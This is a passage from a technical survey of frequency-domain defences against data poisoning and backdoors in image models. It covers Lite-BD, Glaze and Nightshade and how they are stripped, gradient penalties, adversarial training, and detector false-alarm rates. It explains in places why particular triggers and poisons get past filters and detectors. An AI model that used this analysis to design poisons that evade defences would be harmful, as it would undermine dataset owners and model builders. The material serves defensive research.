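A narrower filter should do less damage if the defender can find out which frequencies to remove. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) identifies these frequencies for backdoors by querying the model. The method cleans inputs at test time rather than the training set, and it needs a trained model but uses only the model's output labels.

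The first stage shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it again with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail. If the model now gives a different label, the defender takes the new one. If the label stays the same, the second stage divides the Fourier spectrum into rings and makes one copy of the image for each ring, with that ring removed. The defender queries the model with every copy. If several copies change the label, the defender picks the one that lost the highest frequencies, since removing those harms the content least. The defender then restores its edges with an edge-preserving or sharpening filter. If no copy changes the label, the defender treats the image as clean and keeps the original.

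Miah and Bi tested ten backdoors on CIFAR-10. On average, the better version of Lite-BD lowered the attack success rate from 99.9% to 7.2% and clean accuracy from 93.3% to 88.2%. Some loss of clean accuracy is built into the method because it accepts any change of label, including from right to wrong on a clean image. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 73.4%. On the German traffic signs, the BadNets square still succeeded 54.4% of the time.

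They also ran the two stages separately. The table shows the attack success rate that remained for four of the triggers.

| Trigger | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets square | 4.0% | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| WaNet warping | 6.6% | 98.2% | 4.3% |
| SIG stripes | 95.3% | 3.2% | 22.6% |
| LF, a smooth trigger | 94.4% | 21.1% | 11.1% |

A small square has energy at nearly every frequency, so removing any one ring of frequencies leaves most of that energy in place. Regular stripes have almost all their energy in one ring, and the second stage was far more effective against them. It worked better against the stripes when used alone than after the first stage, so resizing first can make the result worse.

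To clean a training set this way, a defender would first have to train a model on the suspect data and then query it many times for each image. Miah and Bi did not test this use.

### Protections that artists add to their own work

The tool Glaze slightly alters an artist's pictures so that an image generator fine-tuned on them learns the wrong style. Nightshade makes a generator associate words with the wrong concepts, for instance "dog" with features of cats. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) report in *Nightshade* that fewer than 100 poisoned images can control what the generator SDXL produces for a given prompt, and that the damage spreads to related concepts.

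*Glaze* (2023) reports that filtering does not defeat its protection. When an imitator added noise to the pictures or compressed them with JPEG, artists still rated the protection successful more than 87.4% of the time. When the imitator also enlarged the compressed pictures to repair them, the rate stayed above 85.3%. But the artists counted the protection as successful when the imitation was poor, and heavy compression alone can make it poor, as *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) points out. That paper notes that the Glaze tests used only three JPEG quality settings, between 10 and 20, and argues for testing milder compression, at settings between 65 and 95.

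Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that JPEG was the weak part of that attack, because the enlarging model magnified the compression artefacts instead of removing them. The model had been trained on pictures with Gaussian noise, so they replaced the JPEG step with added Gaussian noise. The model then removed much of the protection along with the noise. They tested this and three other methods on the work of ten artists, against Glaze and two similar tools. Participants in a user study judged the best imitations to be as good as those made from unprotected pictures. Using a different fine-tuning script also weakened Glaze considerably, even without any attempt to remove the protection.

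A low-pass filter looks less promising. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) found that the energy Glaze and Nightshade add to a picture follows the directions already strong in its spectrum, rather than spreading out like noise. So a filter that removed the added energy would also remove much of the picture.

Developers of these tools disagree with the researchers who break them about what artists should do. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the developers of Glaze objected that an earlier removal method damages even clean pictures. They also released version 2.1 to resist the attacks that Hönig and colleagues had shown them. On this view, a protection is worth having if it makes imitation harder or worse. Hönig and colleagues reply that artists cannot update pictures already downloaded,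 while an imitator can wait for a better method. They think the tools give a false sense of security and want other kinds of protection.

A company that trains an image generator may see these alterations as sabotage, particularly Nightshade's, which can damage the model for all its users. The company has a legitimate reason to prevent that damage, but it can do so by detecting the altered pictures and leaving them out, which is also what many of the artists want. If it instead filters out the alterations and trains on the pictures, it overrides the owners' refusal to let their work be used.

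## Can training be made less dependent on high frequencies?

A defender can train the model to rely less on fine detail instead of filtering that detail out of every image before training. One method penalizes the model's sensitivity to chosen frequencies, and another removes frequencies at random during training. Training on noisy or adversarial images also makes a model rely more on low frequencies, and it is the only one of these methods that researchers have tested widely on poisoned data.

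### A penalty on the gradient's spectrum

Krishnamachari and colleagues turned their measure of frequency sensitivity into a training penalty. The measure, $P_k$, is the share of the input gradient's power at frequency $k$. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L(x,y)=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(x,y)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{SFS}}(x,y).$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To make a model rely on low frequencies, they penalise its sensitivity to all the others:

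$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFS}}=\sum_{k>N/6}P_k,$$

where $N$ is the width of the image in pixels. On CIFAR-10 this covers every frequency above 5 cycles per image. A gradient with equal power in every coefficient would have about 91% of its power there, so its penalty would be 0.91. Other versions favour middle or high frequencies, or spread the sensitivity evenly. The penalty depends on a gradient, so each training step needs an extra backward pass through the network.

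With $\lambda=0.5$, the low-frequency version reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.9% to 87.1%. On test images that contained only frequencies up to 5 cycles, it raised accuracy from 18.6% to 78.3%. Clean accuracy fell much less on a 25-class subset of ImageNet, from 84.6% to 84.4%.

Filtering the training images gave much lower accuracy than adding a frequency penalty. A network trained on only the middle frequencies of CIFAR-10 was about 33% accurate on clean images, while one trained on whole images with the middle-frequency penalty was about 90% accurate. For high frequencies, the figures were about 15% and 93.5%. The 15% is hard to reconcile with the 90.41% that Cai and colleagues report for training on only the finest detail. They also report 90.41% for the low-pass filter, so one of their two figures may be a misprint.

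Two weaknesses of the penalty would matter against poison. It depends only on the shares of the gradient's power at different frequencies, so a model can satisfy it by becoming more sensitive to low frequencies without becoming less sensitive to high ones. Krishnamachari and colleagues also average the gradient over the three colour channels before transforming it. If a model responds to red and green in equal and opposite ways, those responses cancel and the penalty misses them. Error-minimising noise works largely through such colour differences.

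The shares add up to 1, so at $\lambda=0.5$ the penalty can add at most 0.5 to the loss on an image. A network that guesses among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 10\approx 2.3$. A high-frequency shortcut that predicts the label can therefore reduce the loss early in training by more than the penalty adds.

### Removing frequencies at random

In *Frequency Dropout*, Islam and Glocker (2022) tried to stop networks from learning shortcuts such as the noise of a particular camera or scanner. Their method filters the network's feature maps, the grids of intermediate values that each convolutional layer produces. At each training step, every layer receives a randomly chosen type of filter, which either blurs, emphasises edges, or selects waves of a certain frequency and direction. The filter's settings are also random, and some feature maps stay unfiltered.

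A ResNet-18 trained this way was 90.53% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.24% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with added noise, blur, fog and other damage, accuracy rose from 70.36% to 74.43%. An earlier method that blurs feature maps heavily at first, then gradually less, did almost as well, at 74.17%. These are averages of only two training runs, and the tests covered damaged images and new data sources but not poisoned training data.

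The defender can also remove bands from the images, as Maiya and colleagues did to measure how much a network relies on each band. If a poison occupies one band and the defender removes that band in a quarter of the passes through the data, the network still trains on the poison in the other three quarters, which may be enough to learn a backdoor. Random removal seems more promising against unlearnable examples, because in some passes the network would have to learn from the images' content. But the makers of these poisons can prepare for it, as Cai and colleagues do by removing random bands while they train the generator for FUSE.

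Pushing a network towards low frequencies can also be wrong for some tasks. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied images that differ mainly in texture, where low frequencies can act as a shortcut. Removing low frequencies from both the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%.

Some methods with "frequency" in their names do not concern image frequencies. *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) penalizes differences between the Fourier transforms of a model's outputs for clean and adversarial images. According to *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023), the transform applies to the list of class scores. The order of the classes is arbitrary, so these frequencies do not correspond to detail in the image.

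### Tests on poisoned data

No published experiment appears to have tried a Fourier penalty or random band removal on a poisoned training set. The evidence for both comes from models trained on clean data and tested on perturbed images. Robustness to test-time noise does not show resistance to poison, because poison predicts the label during training and minimizing the loss therefore pushes the model to use it, whereas test-time noise is unrelated to the label.

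The closest test is by Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, who penalised the size of the whole input gradient:

$$\mathcal J=\mathbb E[\mathcal L]+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal L\|^2.$$

By Parseval's theorem, $\|\nabla_x\mathcal L\|^2$ is the gradient's total power over all spatial frequencies, so this penalty weights coarse and fine detail equally. Granziol says it suppresses high frequencies, but he means function frequency, not spatial frequency.

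He trained deep ResNets on CIFAR images, adding a small L-shaped trigger to 2% of the examples and augmenting the data with ordinary cropping and flipping. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate for different penalty strengths $\kappa$ and numbers of passes through the data.

| $\kappa$ | Accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
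|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

The strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor after 90 passes. After 450 passes, accuracy was about 4 points higher, but the backdoor worked 70.68% of the time. These results contradict Granziol's conclusion that the penalty and data augmentation together make networks immune to poisoning. The penalty may only make the network learn the trigger later, in which case a defender would have to know when to stop training.

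Studies of language models give another reason for doubt. *ProtegoFed* (2026) cites work in which the backdoor had a lower function frequency than the clean task and the model learned it faster. This finding led to MuScleLoRA, a defence that places low-rank limits on training. If the same holds for images, a penalty on rapid changes in the output could hinder the clean task more than the backdoor.

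### Side effects of noise and adversarial training

Noise augmentation adds fresh random noise to the training images at every step. Gaussian noise hides a photograph's fine detail most, so the network learns to rely on coarser content. Adversarial training replaces the random noise with the worst perturbation the defender can find within a limit $\rho$:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta'\|\le\rho}\mathcal L\big(f(x+\delta'),y\big)\Big].$$

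Yin and colleagues used Fourier heat maps to show that both methods reduce sensitivity to high frequencies. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and on four of the corruptions, averaged over five severity levels. AutoAugment, in the last column, is a learned mixture of many image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the comparison fair.

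| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.26% | 93.69% | 87.25% | 96.93% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 92.33% | 82.75% | 78.34% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.46% | 80.17% | 76.21% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.25% | 57.03% | 77.00% | 95.26% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 71.94% | 72.63% | 94.63% |

Both methods helped with noise and blur, which mostly affect fine detail, but made results worse for contrast changes and fog, which mostly affect low frequencies. Reducing contrast to a fraction $c$ of its original value multiplies every pixel's distance from the mean brightness by $c$. The change is therefore $-(1-c)$ times the image without its mean, so its spectrum has the same shape as the image's own, with most of the power at low frequencies.

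Yin and colleagues also quote a larger loss on contrast from earlier work by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in which adversarial training cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. In the averages above, the adversarially trained network is only 5 points behind the ordinary one on contrast, compared with 9 points on unaltered images. The two sets of results probably come from different networks, since the ordinary network's average over all severities, 82.25%, is lower than the 85.66% at the most severe level.

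AutoAugment improved accuracy on all four corruptions, so a network can gain robustness to noise without losing it on fog and contrast.

### Why noise that matched fog did not help

Yin and colleagues then tried to protect a network against fog. They measured the average strength of every wave in the benchmark's simulated fog, and trained the network on random noise with those strengths:

$$\text{fog noise}=\sum_{i,j}z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2),$$

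where $U_{i,j}$ is a single wave and $\sigma_{i,j}$ matches its typical strength in fog. The network did become more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but it did worse on the fog itself. Accuracy fell from 96.06% to 90.90% in the lightest fog and from 74.29% to 46.26% in the heaviest.

A power spectrum therefore does not describe a disturbance well enough to train against it. It leaves out the phases, which determine whether a set of waves adds up to a smooth haze or to random blotches. It also leaves out how the disturbance depends on the picture, whereas the noise was independent of the picture. Yin and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that so much of a photograph's content is at low frequencies that a network can't learn to ignore those frequencies as easily as high ones. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

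Maiya and colleagues read Yin and colleagues as claiming that low-frequency training gives no protection at low frequencies, and they dispute this. They trained networks on adversarial perturbations confined to one frequency at a time, and each network became robust at the frequency used. But Yin and colleagues had also found better robustness to individual waves, so the results are compatible. In Maiya and colleagues' tests, training on middle or high frequencies protected against a wider range of attacks than training on low ones.

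Similarly, making a network robust to Gaussian noise does not necessarily stop it from learning a poison pattern with the same kind of spectrum. A single bright pixel has a flat spectrum, as Gaussian noise does, but it is a fixed pattern that the network can learn.

### Adversarial training on unlearnable examples

Adversarial training has a more direct justification against unlearnable examples, which does not depend on frequency. Suppose the poisoner changes an image $x$ by $\delta$, with no pixel changing by more than $\epsilon$. If the defender's limit $\rho$ is at least $\epsilon$, the search for the worst perturbation includes $-\delta$, which restores the original image. Therefore

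$$\mathcal L\big(f(x),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta'\|\le\rho}\mathcal L\big(f(x+\delta+\delta'),y\big).$$

A network with a low worst-case loss on the poisoned images must also have a low loss on the clean originals. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) gave a theoretical case for training networks to minimise this worst-case loss, and tested the defence successfully against six attacks.

Cai and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with every training image poisoned. For comparison, the table includes CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. AR stands for autoregressive perturbations, which the poisoner can generate without seeing the rest of the dataset. OPS stands for one-pixel shortcuts, which change a single pixel in each image.

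| Training images | Ordinary training | CutMix | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66% | 95.50% | 84.99% |
| EMN | 10.16% | 26.19% | 84.80% |
| LSP | 13.54% | 20.89% | 84.59% |
| AR | 11.75% | 18.02% | 83.17% |
| OPS | 15.56% | 76.40% | 11.08% |
| FUSE | 9.41% | 13.09% | 10.80% |

Against EMN, LSP and AR, adversarial training came within 2 points of its accuracy on clean images. A shift towards low frequencies can't fully explain this, because the low-pass filter did little against EMN.

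The one-pixel shortcut gets past the defense because it can change its pixel by far more than the usual limit of 8/255, which puts the clean image outside the range the defender searches. CutMix works much better against it, probably because the pasted region often covers the pixel. FUSE's success is harder to explain because it stays within 8/255. Either the defender's limit was smaller than that, or the network never reached a low worst-case loss on these images, in which case the inequality guarantees nothing.

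*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) reports that poisons gradually lose their effect as the defender raises the perturbation limit in adversarial training, and that this training can weaken them even when its limit is below the poisoner's. But a larger limit reduces clean accuracy more. Some poisoners design their poisons to withstand adversarial training, as in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021). The protection in *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) generally works best when the random perturbations used to make the noise have the same limit as the defender's training, so the poisoner benefits from guessing that limit correctly.

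The defence lowers clean accuracy by about ten points on CIFAR-10. The drop can be much larger on ImageNet, where *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 with no poison in the training data. Training is also slow, because a seven-step search for each perturbation requires about eight times as many passes through the network as ordinary training.

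Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, try to avoid these drawbacks. They first train a surrogate until it relies on the poison's shortcut. They then search up to 18 ordinary image operations, such as shearing, colour changes and blurring, for combinations that raise the surrogate's loss without changing the picture too much. Training on the transformed images gave 80.0% accuracy with error-minimising noise, against 77.29% for randomly chosen operations. That is below the 84.80% from adversarial training and slightly below strong JPEG compression. Random operations did better than the searched combinations on two of the six poisons tested.

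### Noise and adversarial training against backdoors

The effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on whether the training perturbations resemble the trigger. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports an attack that always succeeded after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. With 5% of the data poisoned, the adversarially trained model misclassified 7% of its training examples, compared with 1% for the ordinary model. Those errors probably included most of the poisoned examples, so a defender could look for them there.

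Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested a wider range of perturbations and found that no single type stopped every attack. Perturbations that distort an image's geometry worked well against patch triggers. Combining several types gave satisfactory protection across the attacks they tried. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) describes a defense that creates new poisons during training, so that the network learns to classify correctly despite them. This defense reduced accuracy less than standard adversarial training did.

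Noise can also work against targeted poisons, which aim to make the model misclassify one particular image. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) adds noise computed for each training image to disturb it without much effect on learning, plus weaker random noise that changes at every step. Poisons with a limit of 16/255 then succeeded 10% of the time, and clean accuracy was 91.73%. Random noise that was Gaussian or took only the values $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ generally worked better than noise spread uniformly between them. All three have flat spectra if each pixel's noise is independent, but the uniform noise has only a third of the power of the two-valued kind, which is enough to explain the difference.

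## Why is real fine detail hard to tell from poison?

Frequency-based defences have to separate an attacker's alteration from the original image. A single image doesn't contain enough information for this, so every defence assumes something about what clean images look like. The usual assumption is that they have little energy at high frequencies. Many individual photographs don't fit this assumption, so a detector that finds most of the poison may also flag a large share of the clean images.

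### One image, many possible originals

The defender receives only the image $y=x+\delta$, where $x$ is the original picture and $\delta$ is the perturbation. Any other candidate picture $x'$ is equally consistent with $y$, because the perturbation could be $\delta'=y-x'$.

Even when the size of the perturbation is limited, a poisoned image could have come from an enormous number of originals. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 brightness values. If the attacker can change each value by up to 8 levels out of 255, each has up to 17 possible originals, which allows up to about $17^{3072}$, or $10^{3780}$, possible original images. The Fourier transform does not reduce this number, because at each frequency the defender has only the sum of the original image's coefficient and the perturbation's, both of which are unknown.

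Removing camera noise from a photograph poses the same difficulty. Elad, Kawar and Vaksman (2023), in *Image Denoising*, explain why it needs an assumption about the picture as well as one about the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of receiving $y$ when the original is $x$ is

$$p(y\mid x)\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y-x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The likelihood $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of seeing the noisy image $y$ if the original was $x$, is largest when $x=y$, so judged by the noise alone, the most likely original is the noisy image itself. A denoiser therefore also needs a prior $p(x)$, the probability of each picture before any noise. Bayes' rule combines the two as $p(x\mid y)\propto p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$. Elad and colleagues warn that a filter that only suppresses noise is very likely to damage small details, edges and fine textures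 too.

Poison is harder to remove than camera noise. The designer of a denoiser often knows the strength and distribution of the noise, but an attacker can choose any perturbation within the limit and compute a different one for each picture.

### Clean photographs with unusual spectra

The simplest prior is that a clean picture has a typical spectrum. According to *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025), classical linear filters use this kind of prior, treating noise as mostly high-frequency and natural images as locally smooth.

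But individual photographs vary a great deal. Dyakova, Nordström and Benedict (2025), in *Image statistics substantiate Gaudí's naturalistic design principles*, photographed buildings and woodland in the province of Barcelona and fitted the law $1/f^{\alpha}$ to each photograph's amplitudes between 10 and 100 cycles per image. A smaller $\alpha$ means more fine detail relative to coarse.

| Photographs | Number | Mean $\alpha$ | Standard deviation |
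|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 61 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Buildings by Antoni Gaudí | 27 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| Modern buildings | 29 | 1.55 | 0.18 |
| Modern buildings, matched set without trees | 17 | 1.50 | 0.23 |
| The same buildings with trees in front | 17 | 1.22 | 0.16 |

If a typical natural scene and a typical modern building have equal power at 10 cycles, the natural scene has about 12 times ($10^{2\times0.54}$) the building's power at 100 cycles. Trees in front of a building raise its power at 100 cycles by a factor of about 3.6, although some of that increase may come from the framing, because the photographs with trees also included more sky. Two natural scenes one standard deviation either side of the mean also differ by a factor of 3.6. A faint perturbation can easily add less power than these differences between ordinary photographs.

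Printed text departs from the law in a different way. In *From regular text to artistic writing and artworks*, Melmer, Amirshahi and colleagues (2013) measured eight-line samples of text in 77 serif typefaces. Horizontally, power was almost level from 5 to 40 cycles per image and then fell as about $1/f^{3.6}$. In 200 European graphic artworks, whose spectra resemble those of natural scenes, power fell as roughly $1/f^2$ throughout. If a page of text and an artwork have equal power at 5 cycles, the fitted lines give the page about 120 times the artwork's power at 40 cycles and about six times at 256. A detector that compared middle frequencies with coarse ones would therefore register far too much detail in the page, while one that measured only the slope at the finest frequencies would register the page as unusually smooth.

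Cameras and editing software also add high frequencies. Camera noise is roughly Gaussian when the sensor detects many photons, and it can be strong in poor light. Zeng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images as one of their imitation triggers, so a noisy but unpoisoned photograph resembles the images their detector was trained to flag.

Sharpening usually means subtracting a blurred copy from a picture and adding the difference back. If the blur has a standard deviation of one pixel and the whole difference is added back, sharpening a CIFAR-10 image multiplies its power at 16 cycles by about 4 and its power at one cycle by only 1.04. Enlarging a small picture by copying pixels creates the same kind of false high-frequency patterns as upsampling in a GAN. A picket fence or a striped shirt concentrates energy in a narrow frequency band, as a striped trigger does.

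### An edge and a noise pattern can have the same power spectrum

A power spectrum leaves out phase, which may be one reason that training on fog-like noise did not prepare Yin and colleagues' network for fog. Without phase, it is also hard to tell an edge from noise.

An eight-pixel row with the values 110, 110, 110, 110, 90, 90, 90, 90 contains a clean step. Shifting the row's three-cycle frequency component by a quarter of its wavelength, and leaving the other components alone, gives 107, 107, 117, 103, 93, 93, 83, 97, rounded to whole numbers. The flat stretches are now uneven, but the power at every frequency is unchanged.

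Galerne, Gousseau and Morel (2011), in *Micro-Texture Synthesis by Phase Randomization*, did this to whole photographs. Their method has four steps:

1. Correct the mismatch between opposite borders, which would otherwise turn into strong horizontal and vertical waves.
2. Take the Fourier transform of each colour channel.
3. Add a random angle to the phase of each wave, using the same angles in all three channels so that no false colours appear.
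4. Transform back.

The scrambled picture has the same power spectrum as the border-corrected original. Scrambling made little visible difference to pebbles, wet sand and many samples of wood and fabric. It destroyed brick walls, cracks in bark, knots in wood and leaves large enough to see individually. Roof tiles survived when photographed from far away but not at close range.

A detector that uses only power gives the scrambled and unscrambled versions the same score. Phase could help it recognise the brick wall, because the waves that make up an edge have crests that line up there. Phase would not help with the sand, which already looks like random noise with a particular spectrum. An attacker who added more noise with that spectrum would mainly increase the contrast.

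Phase is also hard for a simple detector to use, because moving a picture sideways by one pixel changes the phase of nearly every wave without changing what the picture shows. That may be why Harder and colleagues' classifier did little better than chance when it used phases alone. Zeng and colleagues' DCT classifier receives all the coefficients, not just their power, so it could in principle learn to recognise edges.

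### The Wiener filter weakens the picture and the poison together

The Wiener filter reduces each frequency according to how much of its power is likely to be noise. Let $S_x$ be the average power of the picture at some frequency and $S_n$ the average power of the perturbation, and suppose that the two are uncorrelated. If the filter multiplies the coefficient by a number $H$, the expected squared error is

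$$(1-H)^2S_x+H^2S_n.$$

The first term is the part of the picture that the filter removes, and the second is the part of the perturbation that it leaves in. The error is smallest when

$$H=\frac{S_x}{S_x+S_n}.$$

*Pushing The Limits of the Wiener Filter in Image Denoising* (Bled and Pitié, 2023) gives this formula for the filter. Substituting it into the error gives $(1-H)S_x$, so a share $1-H$ of the picture's power remains in error.

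For example, suppose a 32-pixel-wide picture has power that falls as $1/f^2$, and a perturbation with the same power at every frequency matches the picture's power at 8 cycles.

| Frequency | Picture's power relative to perturbation | Amplitude kept, for both | Error as a share of the picture's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cycles | 16 | 94% | 6% |
| 8 cycles | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 cycles | 0.25 | 20% | 80% |

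No other multipliers give a smaller average error. Yet at 16 cycles the filtered picture is mostly wrong, and a fifth of the perturbation's amplitude remains. At each frequency, the filter shrinks the picture and the perturbation by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. A network trained on filtered images could learn larger weights for the weakened frequencies and recover the perturbation.

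In practice, the defender doesn't know $S_x$ either. Bled and Pitié describe the usual solution, which is to subtract the noise power from the power of the received image and replace any negative result with zero. This works only if the defender knows the noise power. The formula also assumes that the image has the same statistics everywhere. Statistics vary across a photograph, so practical filters work on overlapping blocks of, for example, 32 by 32 pixels, which is the size of a whole CIFAR-10 image.

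The noise setting makes a considerable difference. On smartphone photographs, replacing an arbitrary noise level with one tuned by hand for each image and colour channel raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 35.06 to 36.58 decibels, which corresponds to about 30% less squared error. A wrong setting can produce ringing, or false ripples around edges and textures. Bled and Pitié could check their results against clean versions of the photographs, which someone cleaning a poisoned dataset doesn't have. A perturbation computed from the picture may also be correlated with it, which breaks another of the filter's assumptions.

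The FTrojan paper tests its own backdoor against Gaussian and Wiener filters. According to Hammoud and colleagues, such defences either fail to neutralise the backdoor or greatly reduce clean accuracy.

### Wavelet thresholds sort detail by size

Unlike a Fourier wave, which extends across the whole image, a wavelet covers only a small area, so its coefficient measures detail of a particular scale at a particular place. A filter can therefore preserve a sharp edge in one part of the image while smoothing the sky in another.

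*The Role of Redundant Bases and Shrinkage Functions in Image Denoising* (2020) traces wavelet shrinkage to work by David Donoho and Iain Johnstone in 1994. The method takes the wavelet transform, shrinks the coefficients and transforms back. The simplest version sets every coefficient below a threshold to zero and keeps the rest.

The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, shows the limits of this method. At the finest scale along a row, its coefficient for two neighbouring pixels $a$ and $b$ is $(a-b)/\sqrt2$.

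| Neighbouring pixels | Source of the difference | Size of coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 103 | Faint texture | 2.1 |
| 100, 110 | Faint checkerboard trigger | 7.1 |
| 80, 140 | Edge of an object | 42.4 |
| 80, 255 | Edge of a white-square trigger | 123.7 |

The size of a coefficient does not depend on whether the detail is real or poison. A threshold of 10 therefore removes the real texture along with the checkerboard, and keeps the white square along with the object's edge. No threshold can remove the checkerboard and keep the texture, which is fainter, or remove the square and keep the object's edge, which is weaker.

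### Networks use detail that people can barely see

Fine detail can help models recognize images, so a defender who removes it all to avoid poison could also remove useful information. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on severely filtered images. With only the highest frequencies left, the models were more than 50% accurate, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. The remaining features were nearly invisible to people, and Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values to show them in print.

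In the same experiment, models that received only low frequencies were more than 30% accurate on images that looked like simple blobs of colour. With a milder filter, which kept the central 45 by 45 Fourier coefficients (about 4% of the total for an image 224 pixels wide), a model reached 70.82% accuracy, compared with 76.23% for one trained on whole images. Much of the information in fine detail therefore duplicates what a network can learn from coarse structure, though removing the detail still lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points.

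Networks also use the spectrum differently from people, who recognise objects mainly from phase. *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (2022) describes an earlier test with an image that combined the phases of a revolver with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle, and concludes that amplitude generally determines a convolutional network's prediction. In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021), networks trained on various combinations of phase and amplitude used both but relied more on amplitude.

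A model's dependence on faint, fine patterns therefore doesn't prove that someone poisoned its data. This dependence also means that a defender can't safely discard detail just because the pictures look the same without it.

### False alarms on a new source of images

Zeng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how often clean detail is mistaken for poison. They trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, then tuned each detector using 100 clean images from the new source and 100 damaged versions of those images. Half of each test set was clean, so the false-alarm rates in the table can be calculated from the published accuracies and detection rates. The detection rates are for the BadNets white square.

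| Detector trained on | Tested on | Detection, before and after tuning | False alarms, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | 99.61%, 95.95% | 63%, 17% |
| German traffic signs | Chinese traffic signs | 86.83%, 87.10% | 71%, 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Chinese traffic signs | 98.01%, 89.83% | 76%, 25% |
| CIFAR-10 and German signs | Chinese traffic signs | 89.88%, 89.80% | 61%, 29% |

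Before tuning, every detector flagged most of the clean images. On German signs, one detector flagged 99.61% of the images with a trigger but also 63% of those without one, so its overall accuracy was only 68.23%.

The imitation triggers may be one cause, because they included coloured rectangles, and a traffic sign is also a flat coloured shape with hard edges. But the detector trained on German signs did just as badly on Chinese ones, so the subject of the photographs can't be the whole explanation. Differences in cameras, cropping, resizing or compression may matter as much.

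Tuning helped a lot, but the detectors still flagged between a quarter and a third of clean Chinese signs, results that Zeng and colleagues consider acceptable. They suggest that a larger training set makes a detector transfer better. The detector trained on both CIFAR-10 and German signs gave the fewest false alarms before tuning, but after tuning the one trained on CIFAR-10 alone gave fewer.

Tuning also reduced the detection rate for Blend on German traffic signs from 96.18% to 45.67%. As the detector learned to classify the signs' normal detail as clean, it evidently learned to classify many of the blended images as clean too.

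Detectors can make many errors even on an attack they were trained to detect. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* tested each of its linear Fourier detectors on new images with the same attack used in its training. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images passed, was 86.9% and 71.0% for two patterns of an attack called CAA, and only 58.7% for a version of FTrojan whose trigger differs from image to image. If errors were equally common on clean and triggered images, the false-alarm rates would be about 13%, 29% and 41%. A more flexible classifier might do better, since a linear one can only add up evidence from separate frequencies.

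Using the trained model doesn't remove the overlap either. Yang and colleagues tested FREAK against their faint checkerboard. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 49.05% of triggered images and 13.86% of clean ones. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the rates were 30.08% and 6.79%. The scores of clean and triggered CIFAR-10 images overlapped substantially, so moving the threshold would mainly reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the trigger, which is high-frequency but too faint to produce the strong anomaly that FREAK relies on.

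### Which clean images does the defender lose?

False alarms probably don't fall on clean images at random, because a photograph's spectrum depends on its subject. Koch, Denzler and Redies (2010), in *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art*, used principal component analysis to reduce the two-dimensional power spectra of many images to 15 numbers each, which were enough to partly separate categories such as natural scenes, objects, faces and plants. *Computational and Experimental Approaches to Visual Aesthetics* cites related work in which photographs of simple objects and plants did not follow the usual law, and photographs of faces had steeper spectra than portraits drawn by artists.

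None of the 29 modern buildings in the Barcelona photographs had an $\alpha$ between 1 and 1.2, the range typical of natural scenes. A defender who calibrated a slope test on modern buildings could therefore flag ordinary landscapes. The test could also flag some of the same buildings when trees stood in front of them, since about 6 of the 17 photographed that way moved into that range.

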